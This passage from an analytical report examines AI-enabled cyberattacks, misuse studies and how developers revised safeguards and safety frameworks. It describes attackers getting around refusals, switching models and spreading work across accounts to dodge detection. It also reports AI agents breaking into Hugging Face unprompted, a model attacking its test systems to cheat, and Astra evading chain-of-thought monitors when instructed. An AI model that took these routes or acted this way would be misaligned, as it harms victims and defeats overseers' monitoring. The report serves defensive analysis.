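A provider can't block attackers who run a model themselves. Exploit_agent used both hosted and local models, so if one company had blocked it, the attackers could have shifted work to their local models. It is unknown how much worse it would then have performed. If the commercial models wrote the exploits and the local ones only sorted results, a ban would have stopped the most important part. The best public hosted models are still some months ahead of those that anyone can download, which helps with difficult work, but an attacker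 who only needs to try weak passwords may not need the better model.

The scaffolding is even harder to withdraw. ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and discontinued it in November after attackers abused it, according to The Hacker News. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it. By November, the attackers at the internet provider had replaced it with a modified, renamed version of ARTEX.

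### Older models and human decisions

In the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic credits the newer models' strong cyber safeguards, which may well have helped. But the report covers a period starting in December 2025, and attackers could not have used Mythos until Anthropic released it in April 2026. The report also includes only the misuse that Anthropic found.

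Attackers did a great deal of harm with weaker models, whatever kept them from using the strongest ones. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on a developer's most capable model because it is most likely to reach a new threshold. If a developer protects only that model, attackers can still use last year's version with better scaffolding, often through someone else's API key. GTG-50029 got into 14 organisations using no more than that.

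In most of Anthropic's cases, people chose the targets, reviewed what the agents found and decided how to make money from it. GTG-20006's operator made each targeting decision, while scheduled programs renewed stolen logins and copied victims' files without anyone present. GTG-10007 had 13 agents collecting military documents and other public material on a schedule, including while the students were away.

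Attackers have good reasons to keep this division. Finding a weak password is easy to automate because each login attempt either works or fails. Choosing a victim who will pay, or who is worth the risk of arrest, depends on things that are harder to check. An extortionist also has little to gain from automating a negotiation that takes an hour and may bring in $500,000.

A developer that required stronger safeguards only after a fully automated attack would have left its safeguards unchanged through nearly all of the attacks in 2026. For this reason, Anthropic assesses autonomy and harm separately. Autonomy reduces the effort each attack takes and lets one person run more of them, but the damage depends on whom the attackers target and what they take. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic investigated, a person had directed every step.

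## What counts of many incidents show

Companies tend to publicise attacks that seem new or serious, so the best-known cases are a poor guide to what attackers usually do with AI. Three broader sources give a better idea: Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned, a public list of 289 reported incidents, and an analysis by Verizon, the American telecoms company, of more than 22,000 data breaches.

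The counts suggest that the extortion and espionage operations of 2025 were unusual. Most of the banned users had Claude help write malicious programs, and few used it to move through a victim's network. In the public list, the share of incidents in which AI carried out part of the attack rose from zero in 2024 to 45% in 2026. Attackers probably gave AI more of the work, but companies may also have become better at spotting such attacks and more willing to report them.

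### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that automated safeguards or investigators had identified over the year to March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations.

| What the users had Claude help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other tools | 69% |
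| Disguising malicious code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Disabling or getting around security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Not all of these entries are completed attacks. An account counts as collecting data whether Claude took the files itself or only wrote code to take them.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these attackers had an agent, but they used it mainly to prepare attacks. The agent typically builds the tools and a person uses them. A threat model that covers only advice or fully automated attacks would describe this usual case poorly.

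The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to notice, and attackers who are good at hiding may use Claude differently. It also leaves out accounts that Anthropic banned before they contained enough activity to classify. Attackers can spread their work over many accounts, as GTG-1002 did, which can make each account look less ambitious than the whole operation.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three components:

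| Component | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, with more points for products that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible damage |

A user who openly develops ransomware in Claude Code but has no known victim might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 5 for impact, for a total of 55. The score measures how worrying the account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

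The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Nearly all of that increase must have been from low to medium, because Verizon, which received 11 months of the same data covering 793 accounts, reports that less than 1% of them scored high or critical.

A small change in the scores could have produced much of the rise. Roughly half the accounts fell on each side of the line between low and medium, so many probably had scores close to it. If the line were at 45 points and 23 of every 100 accounts had 44, one extra point for each of those accounts would produce the whole increase.

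The attackers' techniques changed much less than their risk categories did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more common and phishing became 8.6% less common, so attackers seemed to be using Claude at somewhat later stages of their attacks.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection could also explain the rise. Anthropic started building a classifier for operations like GTG-2002's at about the time the second half began. If it then caught more people who were using Claude inside victims' networks, the average score would have risen even if attackers as a whole had not changed. The researchers could check this by comparing only the accounts that the same detection methods would have caught in both halves.

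They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a rising share of a selected sample. The twelfth month added only 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 a month before that, though investigators may not have finished examining the newest accounts.

### Skilled and unskilled attackers

The correlation between an account's technical skill and the rest of its score was 0.28, so differences in skill explained only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users attempted about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques alone would therefore tell an investigator little about a user's skill.

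But Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use. It may have credited users with its own competence, or mistaken a hurried expert for a beginner. Errors of this kind usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. If Claude's grades had a correlation of 0.6 with real skill, a true correlation of about 0.47 would appear as 0.28.

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, came to a different conclusion from records attackers had left on their own machines. Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor log the user's prompts, and Talos collected many of these logs. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI. Novices got malicious programs to work, but the programs did little and the novices struggled to improve them. Experts pushed the models to produce much more sophisticated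 tools.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Talos looked at the quality of the results, while Anthropic's score also gives points for intent, the choice of product and possible damage. A beginner who produces a clumsy but working program may have gained more from the model than an expert who finishes a better one in half the time. Neither study measures this uplift, because neither compares what attackers did with the model to what they could have done without it.

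The Talos logs are also evidence against the belief that refusals would stop obvious abuse. Biasini found that, on every model and platform, most attackers got models to comply without sophisticated tricks. One attacker who met resistance switched to a model without safeguards. The logs come from several companies' products, so the problem isn't limited to Claude. They probably understate how well refusals work, though, because Talos is less likely to examine the machine of someone who gave up after a refusal.

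### What a list of techniques leaves out

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques is evidently a poor indicator of how dangerous an attacker is.

Suppose two attackers both scan a network, break in, steal passwords, move to another computer and copy files. One asks Claude for help with each step and spends five weeks attacking a single company. The other uses an agent that chooses each step based on the result of the last, and attacks 30 companies in the same five weeks. A list of techniques would have the same five entries for both attackers, because it doesn't record the order of the steps, how long they took, how many victims there were or who decided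 what to do next.

ATT&CK was a natural choice for the study because investigators everywhere use it, but it limited the findings to techniques that ATT&CK already listed.

GTG-1002's score of 100 doesn't prove that orchestration set it apart, though Guru and colleagues may be right that it did. No component of the score measures orchestration directly. The closest is the extra credit for using a product that can automate actions, and most of the accounts would have received that. GTG-1002 would also have scored highly for hiding its connections and breaking into government systems, even if its operators had typed every command. A better test would compare attackers with similar targets and aims, some with elaborate scaffolding and some without.

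Users who attempted lateral movement had higher scores, but the scoring method may have produced part of this link, since Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. The ranking of accounts barely changed when they removed technical skill from the score, so it doesn't depend on the skill grades. Only a comparison with confirmed damage could show that high-scoring accounts do more harm.

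### A public list of 289 incidents

Other companies' cases, and those reported by governments and the press, appear in a list that Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built over a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, warns that he has probably missed some incidents and got others wrong. By 17 November, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contained 289 attacks:

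| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The AI was semi-autonomous in 67 of the 92 cases of "attack work" and ran on its own in only 25. In the other 197 incidents it assisted a person, for example by writing an e-mail or imitating somebody's voice.

The list grades the evidence that AI played a part in each incident. A case is "confirmed" if a model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was used and has evidence such as recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. It is "suspected" if the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on an attacker's claim. The list has 146 confirmed cases, 110 strong ones and 33 suspected ones.

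Even a confirmed case may be uncertain in some details, because the grade mainly reflects whether the attacker used AI, not how much of the attack the AI ran. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have accounts from two or more independent publishers. If a company overstates how autonomous an attack was, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with the espionage campaign, the list will often have no second account to check it against.

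Chance probably doesn't explain the increase after 2024. If AI had done attack work in 16% of incidents that year, as it did in 2025, a random sample of 27 incidents would have had less than a 1% chance of including no such case. But publishers don't choose incidents at random. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks, and an agent does the work in 100 of them. If companies write up half of those 100 but only 5% of the other 900, they will publish 50 agent attacks and 45 others. More than half of the published cases will involve an agent, although the true share is 10%.

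The bias could explain the rise as well only if it had grown. That is plausible, because Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 attracted worldwide attention and gave other investigators a reason to look for agents. The mix of cases also changed. Ten of the 27 incidents in 2024 involved faked voices or video, where there is no network for an agent to attack.

Counts also depend on how each list divides reports into incidents. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint disclosure of February 2024 accounts for five of that year's 27 incidents because it named five groups. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) treats Anthropic's whole study of 832 accounts as one entry.

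All these lists cover a tiny part of cybercrime. Verizon recorded more than 22,000 breaches in about a year, while Miessler found 80 AI incidents in 2025. Yet John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to Cybersecurity Dive. If he is roughly right, most attacks that use AI are missing from public lists. Their total number would then matter less than how much of the work AI does in each.

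Miessler's count of scaffolding programs is more useful for that question. He found 154 open-source programs that help AI agents attack computer systems. Published reports show 26 groups using 14 of them in real operations and link seven to confirmed breaches.

### What Verizon saw from the victims' side

AI companies see what attackers ask for but often can't see what happens to the victim. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using data from police forces, forensic companies, law firms, insurers and others. These organisations usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so Verizon compared their data with what Anthropic had seen on Claude.

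Phishing accounted for 44% of the techniques that attackers worked on with Claude for getting into a network. Yet Verizon found that phishing began 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Better-written messages may not fool many more employees, or companies may have improved their defences at the same time. The number of successful phishing attacks could also have risen without changing the share, if other breaches rose at the same rate.

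Attackers also asked Claude for help exploiting software flaws, which made up 32% of the techniques for breaking into systems. Verizon found that the share of breaches that involved exploiting a flaw rose from 18% to 32%. AI may have contributed to the rise, but so may slower repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the most critical known flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

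The comparison is more useful for judging whether developers should worry mainly about novel techniques. For each technique the banned users attempted, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs or hacking tools already used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, similarly finds that AI is speeding up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new types is limited.

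These figures suggest that most attackers use old methods, while a single case such as GTG-2002's shows only that an attacker can do well with them. But Verizon's method couldn't have detected a completely new technique, because it too relied on ATT&CK's list. Even 2.5% of the 9,897 observations is about 250, and a few uses of rare techniques might do more damage than thousands of uses of common ones. Verizon's breach data also end in October 2025, before most of the incidents on Miessler's list and before the 2026 attacks on undocumented flaws.

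### Harms that the counts leave out

None of these sources adds up the losses from AI-enabled attacks, so they can't show whether developers were right to set thresholds only for very large harms. If the 177 incidents of 2026 cost victims an average of $1 million, the total would be $177 million. If publishers reported only one attack in 100 and the unreported attacks cost as much on average, the total would be $17.7 billion.

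In Verizon's figures for ransomware in general, the median payment was $139,875, and 69% of victims didn't pay. GTG-2002 demanded between $75,000 and about $500,000, so his demands were within the ordinary range for this kind of crime, even if his methods were unusual.

Fraud is harder to find in the totals. Verizon's report doesn't cover fraud against individuals, and Anthropic's study includes only people who broke its rules on cyberattacks. MIT's breakdown of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, does cover fraud. A language model sorted the entries by type, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

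A North Korean worker who asks Claude to fix a web page would probably not appear in that study. Miessler's list does include Okta's findings about the remote-worker scheme, but they count as one incident, the same as a fake kidnapping call in 2023, even though the scheme involves thousands of people.

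## How threat models and safeguards were revised

Since mid-2025, developers have changed their safeguards against attackers more than they have changed the frameworks that determine when safeguards are required. Anthropic based several new detection methods on the attackers it had investigated, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had no capability threshold for cyberattacks in July 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, partly because its own models had broken into another company's systems. Neither company lists the remote workers, the extortionist GTG-2002 or the espionage group GTG-1002 among its reasons for revising its framework.

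### Anthropic's policy after 2025

During the extortion and espionage operations, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to release a model only if it was well short of the policy's thresholds or already had the required safeguards. Anthropic replaced that rule in February 2026. The policy's first version had committed the company to pausing if it could not protect a model adequately, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI.

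The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough trust and access to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers systems that could do the work of top research teams. A model could become very good at breaking into networks without reaching any of these thresholds.

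Only the fourth threshold covers cyberattacks, and it does so indirectly. It applies once a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic recommends that the model's developer then show that no users, even those backed by leading states, have become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include a catastrophic cyberattack. But an agent can run hundreds of ordinary break-ins long before it reaches that threshold.

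On autonomy, the policy covers AI systems that sabotage the people who rely on them or dangerously speed up research. It still has no threshold for an AI agent that follows a criminal's instructions.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model it offers to the public. Under the previous policy, the main reason for a full assessment was a new model or a large gain in ability. The regular reports could help with the older models that attackers used in 2026, because they could reveal that a model had become more dangerous since its release as attackers built better scaffolding for it. However, the reports have to cover only the threat models in the policy's table. Anthropic must explain how it chooses any others, but it could leave cyberattacks out.

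The Usage Policy still covers fraud. Anthropic wrote that it wants to keep the framework "focused on our most central measures" against catastrophe, and that other work addresses other harms.

Anthropic also publishes short explanations of its updates. For versions 3.1 to 3.3, it cites a clearer definition of the research threshold, new powers for the trust that helps govern the company, and a weapons threshold that better fits "the threat model of concern". It does not mention a misuse case in any of these explanations.

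Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though its newest models have some of its strictest cyber safeguards. Because the policy doesn't require those safeguards, Anthropic could weaken them without changing the policy.

### OpenAI's new pathway, and the frameworks of Google and Meta

OpenAI kept the thresholds it had published in April 2025, and its models began to reach them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text, and that a later model scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its High level, citing these scores and models' growing ability to work alone for long periods. Its explanation doesn't mention the espionage campaign that Anthropic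 had disclosed a month earlier.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August, it had evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. By then, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no criminal had told them to.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave these two developments as the reasons for a broader approach. The company said its framework would cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on rules for the evidence it would need before continuing a large training run. OpenAI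 seems not to have published a replacement for the April 2025 framework by early December.

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to revise its threat model. When preparing Astra for release, the company set out two pathways to severe cyber harm: a malicious person uses the model, or the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. It then built a test based on the incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

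OpenAI described no such test based on a misuse case. Its pathway for malicious users covers exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems and complete attacks on hardened targets. The tests it described match that concern, but GTG-2002 needed none of the abilities they measured. In those tests, Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, and it worked with experts to find new ways to break into a browser and an operating system.

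OpenAI removed manipulation from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. To meet its legal duties, it published a separate framework in May 2026 that includes "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). European rules use that term mainly for attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, so they would not obviously cover a programmer who gives an employer a false name.

In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign two months later, so the update could not have been a response to the disclosure. In January 2026, Meta was still the exception in having a threshold for fraud. The Frontier Model Forum's survey of cyber thresholds that month listed Meta's threshold for large-scale scams.

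### Detecting patterns across a session

The cases had a clearer influence on Anthropic's detection systems. In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues wrote that the company had updated its classifiers to recognise the highest-risk attackers and expanded its use of probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. It was also developing signals for behaviour that MITRE ATT&CK does not list, such as long attacks that run without a person and agents that decide for themselves what to try next, both of which set GTG-1002 apart.

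Patterns can reveal an attacker even when each request looks innocent. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and each of five warning signs appears in 90% of attackers' accounts and 10% of honest ones. Flagging every account with one sign would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 honest customers. If the signs are independent, flagging only accounts with all five would flag about 59 attackers and 10 honest customers, few enough for human investigators to check in a few days.

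Real warning signs are correlated. An honest security tester may scan networks, try passwords and write exploits in one afternoon, so the true number of false alarms would be much higher than if the signs were independent. An attacker can also spread the signs over several accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

OpenAI also improved its safeguards for Astra so that they can better connect one conversation with another. It monitors more of the history of users it considers high-risk, and the model refuses a wider range of their requests. This lets OpenAI restrict suspicious accounts without placing the same limits on every programmer. But the stricter treatment begins only after OpenAI suspects an account, and an attacker with a stolen key starts with the key owner's good record.

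Monitoring long sessions is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring its own models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity becomes apparent. Anthropic's alert about GTG-1002 came within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, and Claude needed only one to four hours for a break-in. A provider that could monitor customers as closely as OpenAI monitors its own models might interrupt an attack during the break-in, but this would be harder with customers because the provider doesn't know what each one has permission to do.

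OpenAI has extended part of this monitoring to Astra's customers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company checks all use of Astra that involves tools for signs that the model is acting without authorisation. It also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought (the working notes that monitors read), and that in some tests it evaded the monitors when told to. An attacker could presumably give it the same instruction.

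### Blocking requests and checking who is asking

Anthropic's most capable models now block some requests immediately. Guru and colleagues give ransomware development and mass data theft as examples. GTG-5004, which sold ransomware, had asked Claude over several months to help develop it, and GTG-2002 had used Claude to steal data on a large scale. An immediate block would have stopped both at that step if it had recognised what they were doing, whereas Anthropic banned them only after investigators had noticed them.

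Anthropic handles more ambiguous tasks, which both attackers and defenders do, through its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals whose applications it accepts can continue work that the safeguards might otherwise block. OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and then admit more defenders.

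These schemes depend on telling defenders from attackers, but some people are both. One of the students in the GTG-10007 espionage operation had interned at a security company, so an employment check could have supported an application from him. North Korean workers have passed background checks with stolen identities. Even so, a false application takes more time than a lie typed into a prompt, and it leaves a record.

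The limits also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will prevent some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws. Long-running tasks that have nothing to do with security may also stop unexpectedly. OpenAI expects to reduce these problems over time.

Only a few published numbers measure how well the new safeguards work. On OpenAI's tests of ways to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the older model. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and ten refusals in a row should attract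 attention.

Anthropic's June report gave no figures for how much its new classifiers and blocks had reduced misuse. Anthropic could run them on the stored records of GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 and publish the point, if any, at which they would have stopped each attack. OpenAI did something similar for the Hugging Face incident and concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented it. Such a test can overstate how well defences work if the developer has already tuned them to the case, so including attacks that the designers had not studied would make it more informative.

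### The same model with different limits

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains that both share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic set strict limits for the public without taking the same abilities away from defenders.

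The early record is encouraging. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Across the seven kinds of misuse in the report, the only misuse it reported on these models was a case of illicit distillation, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train a competing one. But these models were available for only part of the period, so a better measure of the safeguards would be how often attackers tried the same kinds of request on Fable and on an older model, and how often each model helped.

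Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. General skill at programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of the remaining hacking ability, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

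The method does have an advantage for a company that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did in November. A filter on the company's own servers cannot affect somebody who runs a downloaded copy, but that copy will still lack the omitted knowledge until the user restores it, perhaps by training the model on the missing material. Some criminals won't make that effort, though the simplest attacks may not need the omitted knowledge.

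### What the law counts as a severe incident

GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk requires, among other things, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The incident must also take one of three forms. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The law names extortion and theft by deception among those crimes, so all three cases resemble acts on its list. But people stayed involved in each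 of them:

| Case | What people did | Known scale of the harm | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote workers | Asked for help and used the answers themselves | Small losses for each employer; hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total, by the FBI's estimate | No |
| GTG-2002 | Set the goal, supplied the methods and chose the victims | Demands of roughly $8.5 million at most | No |
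| GTG-1002 | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | Not published | Probably not |

All three cases began before the law took effect, so the comparison is hypothetical. If a person directed an agent through a cyberattack that cost $5 billion, the attack could fall outside the law's definition. The same attack by an unattended agent would count, which is odd because the victims would lose just as much.

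Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The main categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. On the published facts, none of the three cases would have required a report, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily.

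Anthropic and OpenAI keep these legal definitions apart from their main frameworks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with California's SB 53 in a separate document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer may therefore have to report an incident that would not count as severe under its own framework.

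The European code asks developers to assess four risks in particular, including large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but it sets no minimum financial loss or death toll. GTG-1002's campaign fits the cyberattack description fairly well. GTG-2002's campaign fits less well because his methods were ordinary, and the remote workers' fraud hardly fits.

Developers who follow the code must also report serious incidents involving their model. These include a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline for a first report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

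The last category could cover far smaller cases than SB 53 does. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a regulator might count a large theft of Europeans' medical or political records. Anthropic has not named GTG-2002's victims or said how many were in Europe, so there is no way to tell whether his case would qualify. The activist's 2026 theft of political data from European parties is more likely to qualify. The case of a North Korean worker who quietly earned a salary probably would not, even though the money went to a weapons programme.

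### Whether frameworks should cover smaller harms

People who want to reserve frameworks for catastrophes can point out that usage policies led to bans in all three cases, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also predicted that somebody would notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened, and events have broadly fitted that prediction. Anthropic found GTG-2002, used the case to improve its detection, and received an automatic alert about GTG-1002 a few weeks later, though the improvements may not have produced the alert.

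Triggering a framework also slows development. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. If an $8.5 million extortion campaign required the same response, developers would be responding to emergencies constantly, because ordinary cybercrime regularly causes losses that large. Staff handling these cases would have less time to work on attacks that could kill thousands of people.

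The opposing view is based on when and how Anthropic found these attackers. Anthropic banned GTG-2002 after he had copied data from his victims, and apparently found him only because analysts happened to be looking. It traced the remote workers through public reports and information from others, by which time most of their activity looked like that of people who already had jobs. Some of GTG-1002's targets had also lost sensitive data. A usage policy can forbid such activity, but it doesn't oblige a company to test before release whether it could detect an agent stealing from one organisation after another.

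The known cases also do not show how well usage policies work, because nobody can count the operations that providers missed. Finding 20 serious operations would mean the policy was working well if there were 25 in total, and failing if there were 200, but the public would read about the same 20 cases either way. Defenders of the present division need an estimate of the total before they can call these discoveries a success.

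In the case of the remote workers, a test before release would probably have shown that Claude was good at programming and office English, which Anthropic already knew. The company could not have withheld those abilities without withholding the product. A fraud threshold would not have supplied the outside information that led Anthropic to the workers, though better sharing of intelligence might have.

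That answer is much weaker for the extortion and espionage cases. Before releasing Claude Code, Anthropic could have hired a few skilled testers to attack a hundred practice networks with it and measured how many they breached before its monitoring detected them. The result might have prompted Anthropic to build the classifier for that kind of attack before GTG-2002 appeared. But a threshold alone would not have guaranteed this. OpenAI had one throughout 2025, yet its published tests have focused on harder technical problems than those GTG-2002 faced.

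Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a single threshold must trigger every safeguard in a framework. A company could keep its high bar for pausing training or withholding a model and still accept less demanding duties for smaller harms. It could test new agent products for misuse before release, add up losses across a whole campaign instead of one incident, and publish how long each attacker was active before being banned. Publishing those times would also give both sides better evidence. Usage policies would look adequate for most crime if the typical delay fell from months to hours, but the case for binding rules would be much stronger if it stayed at several weeks while agents became faster.
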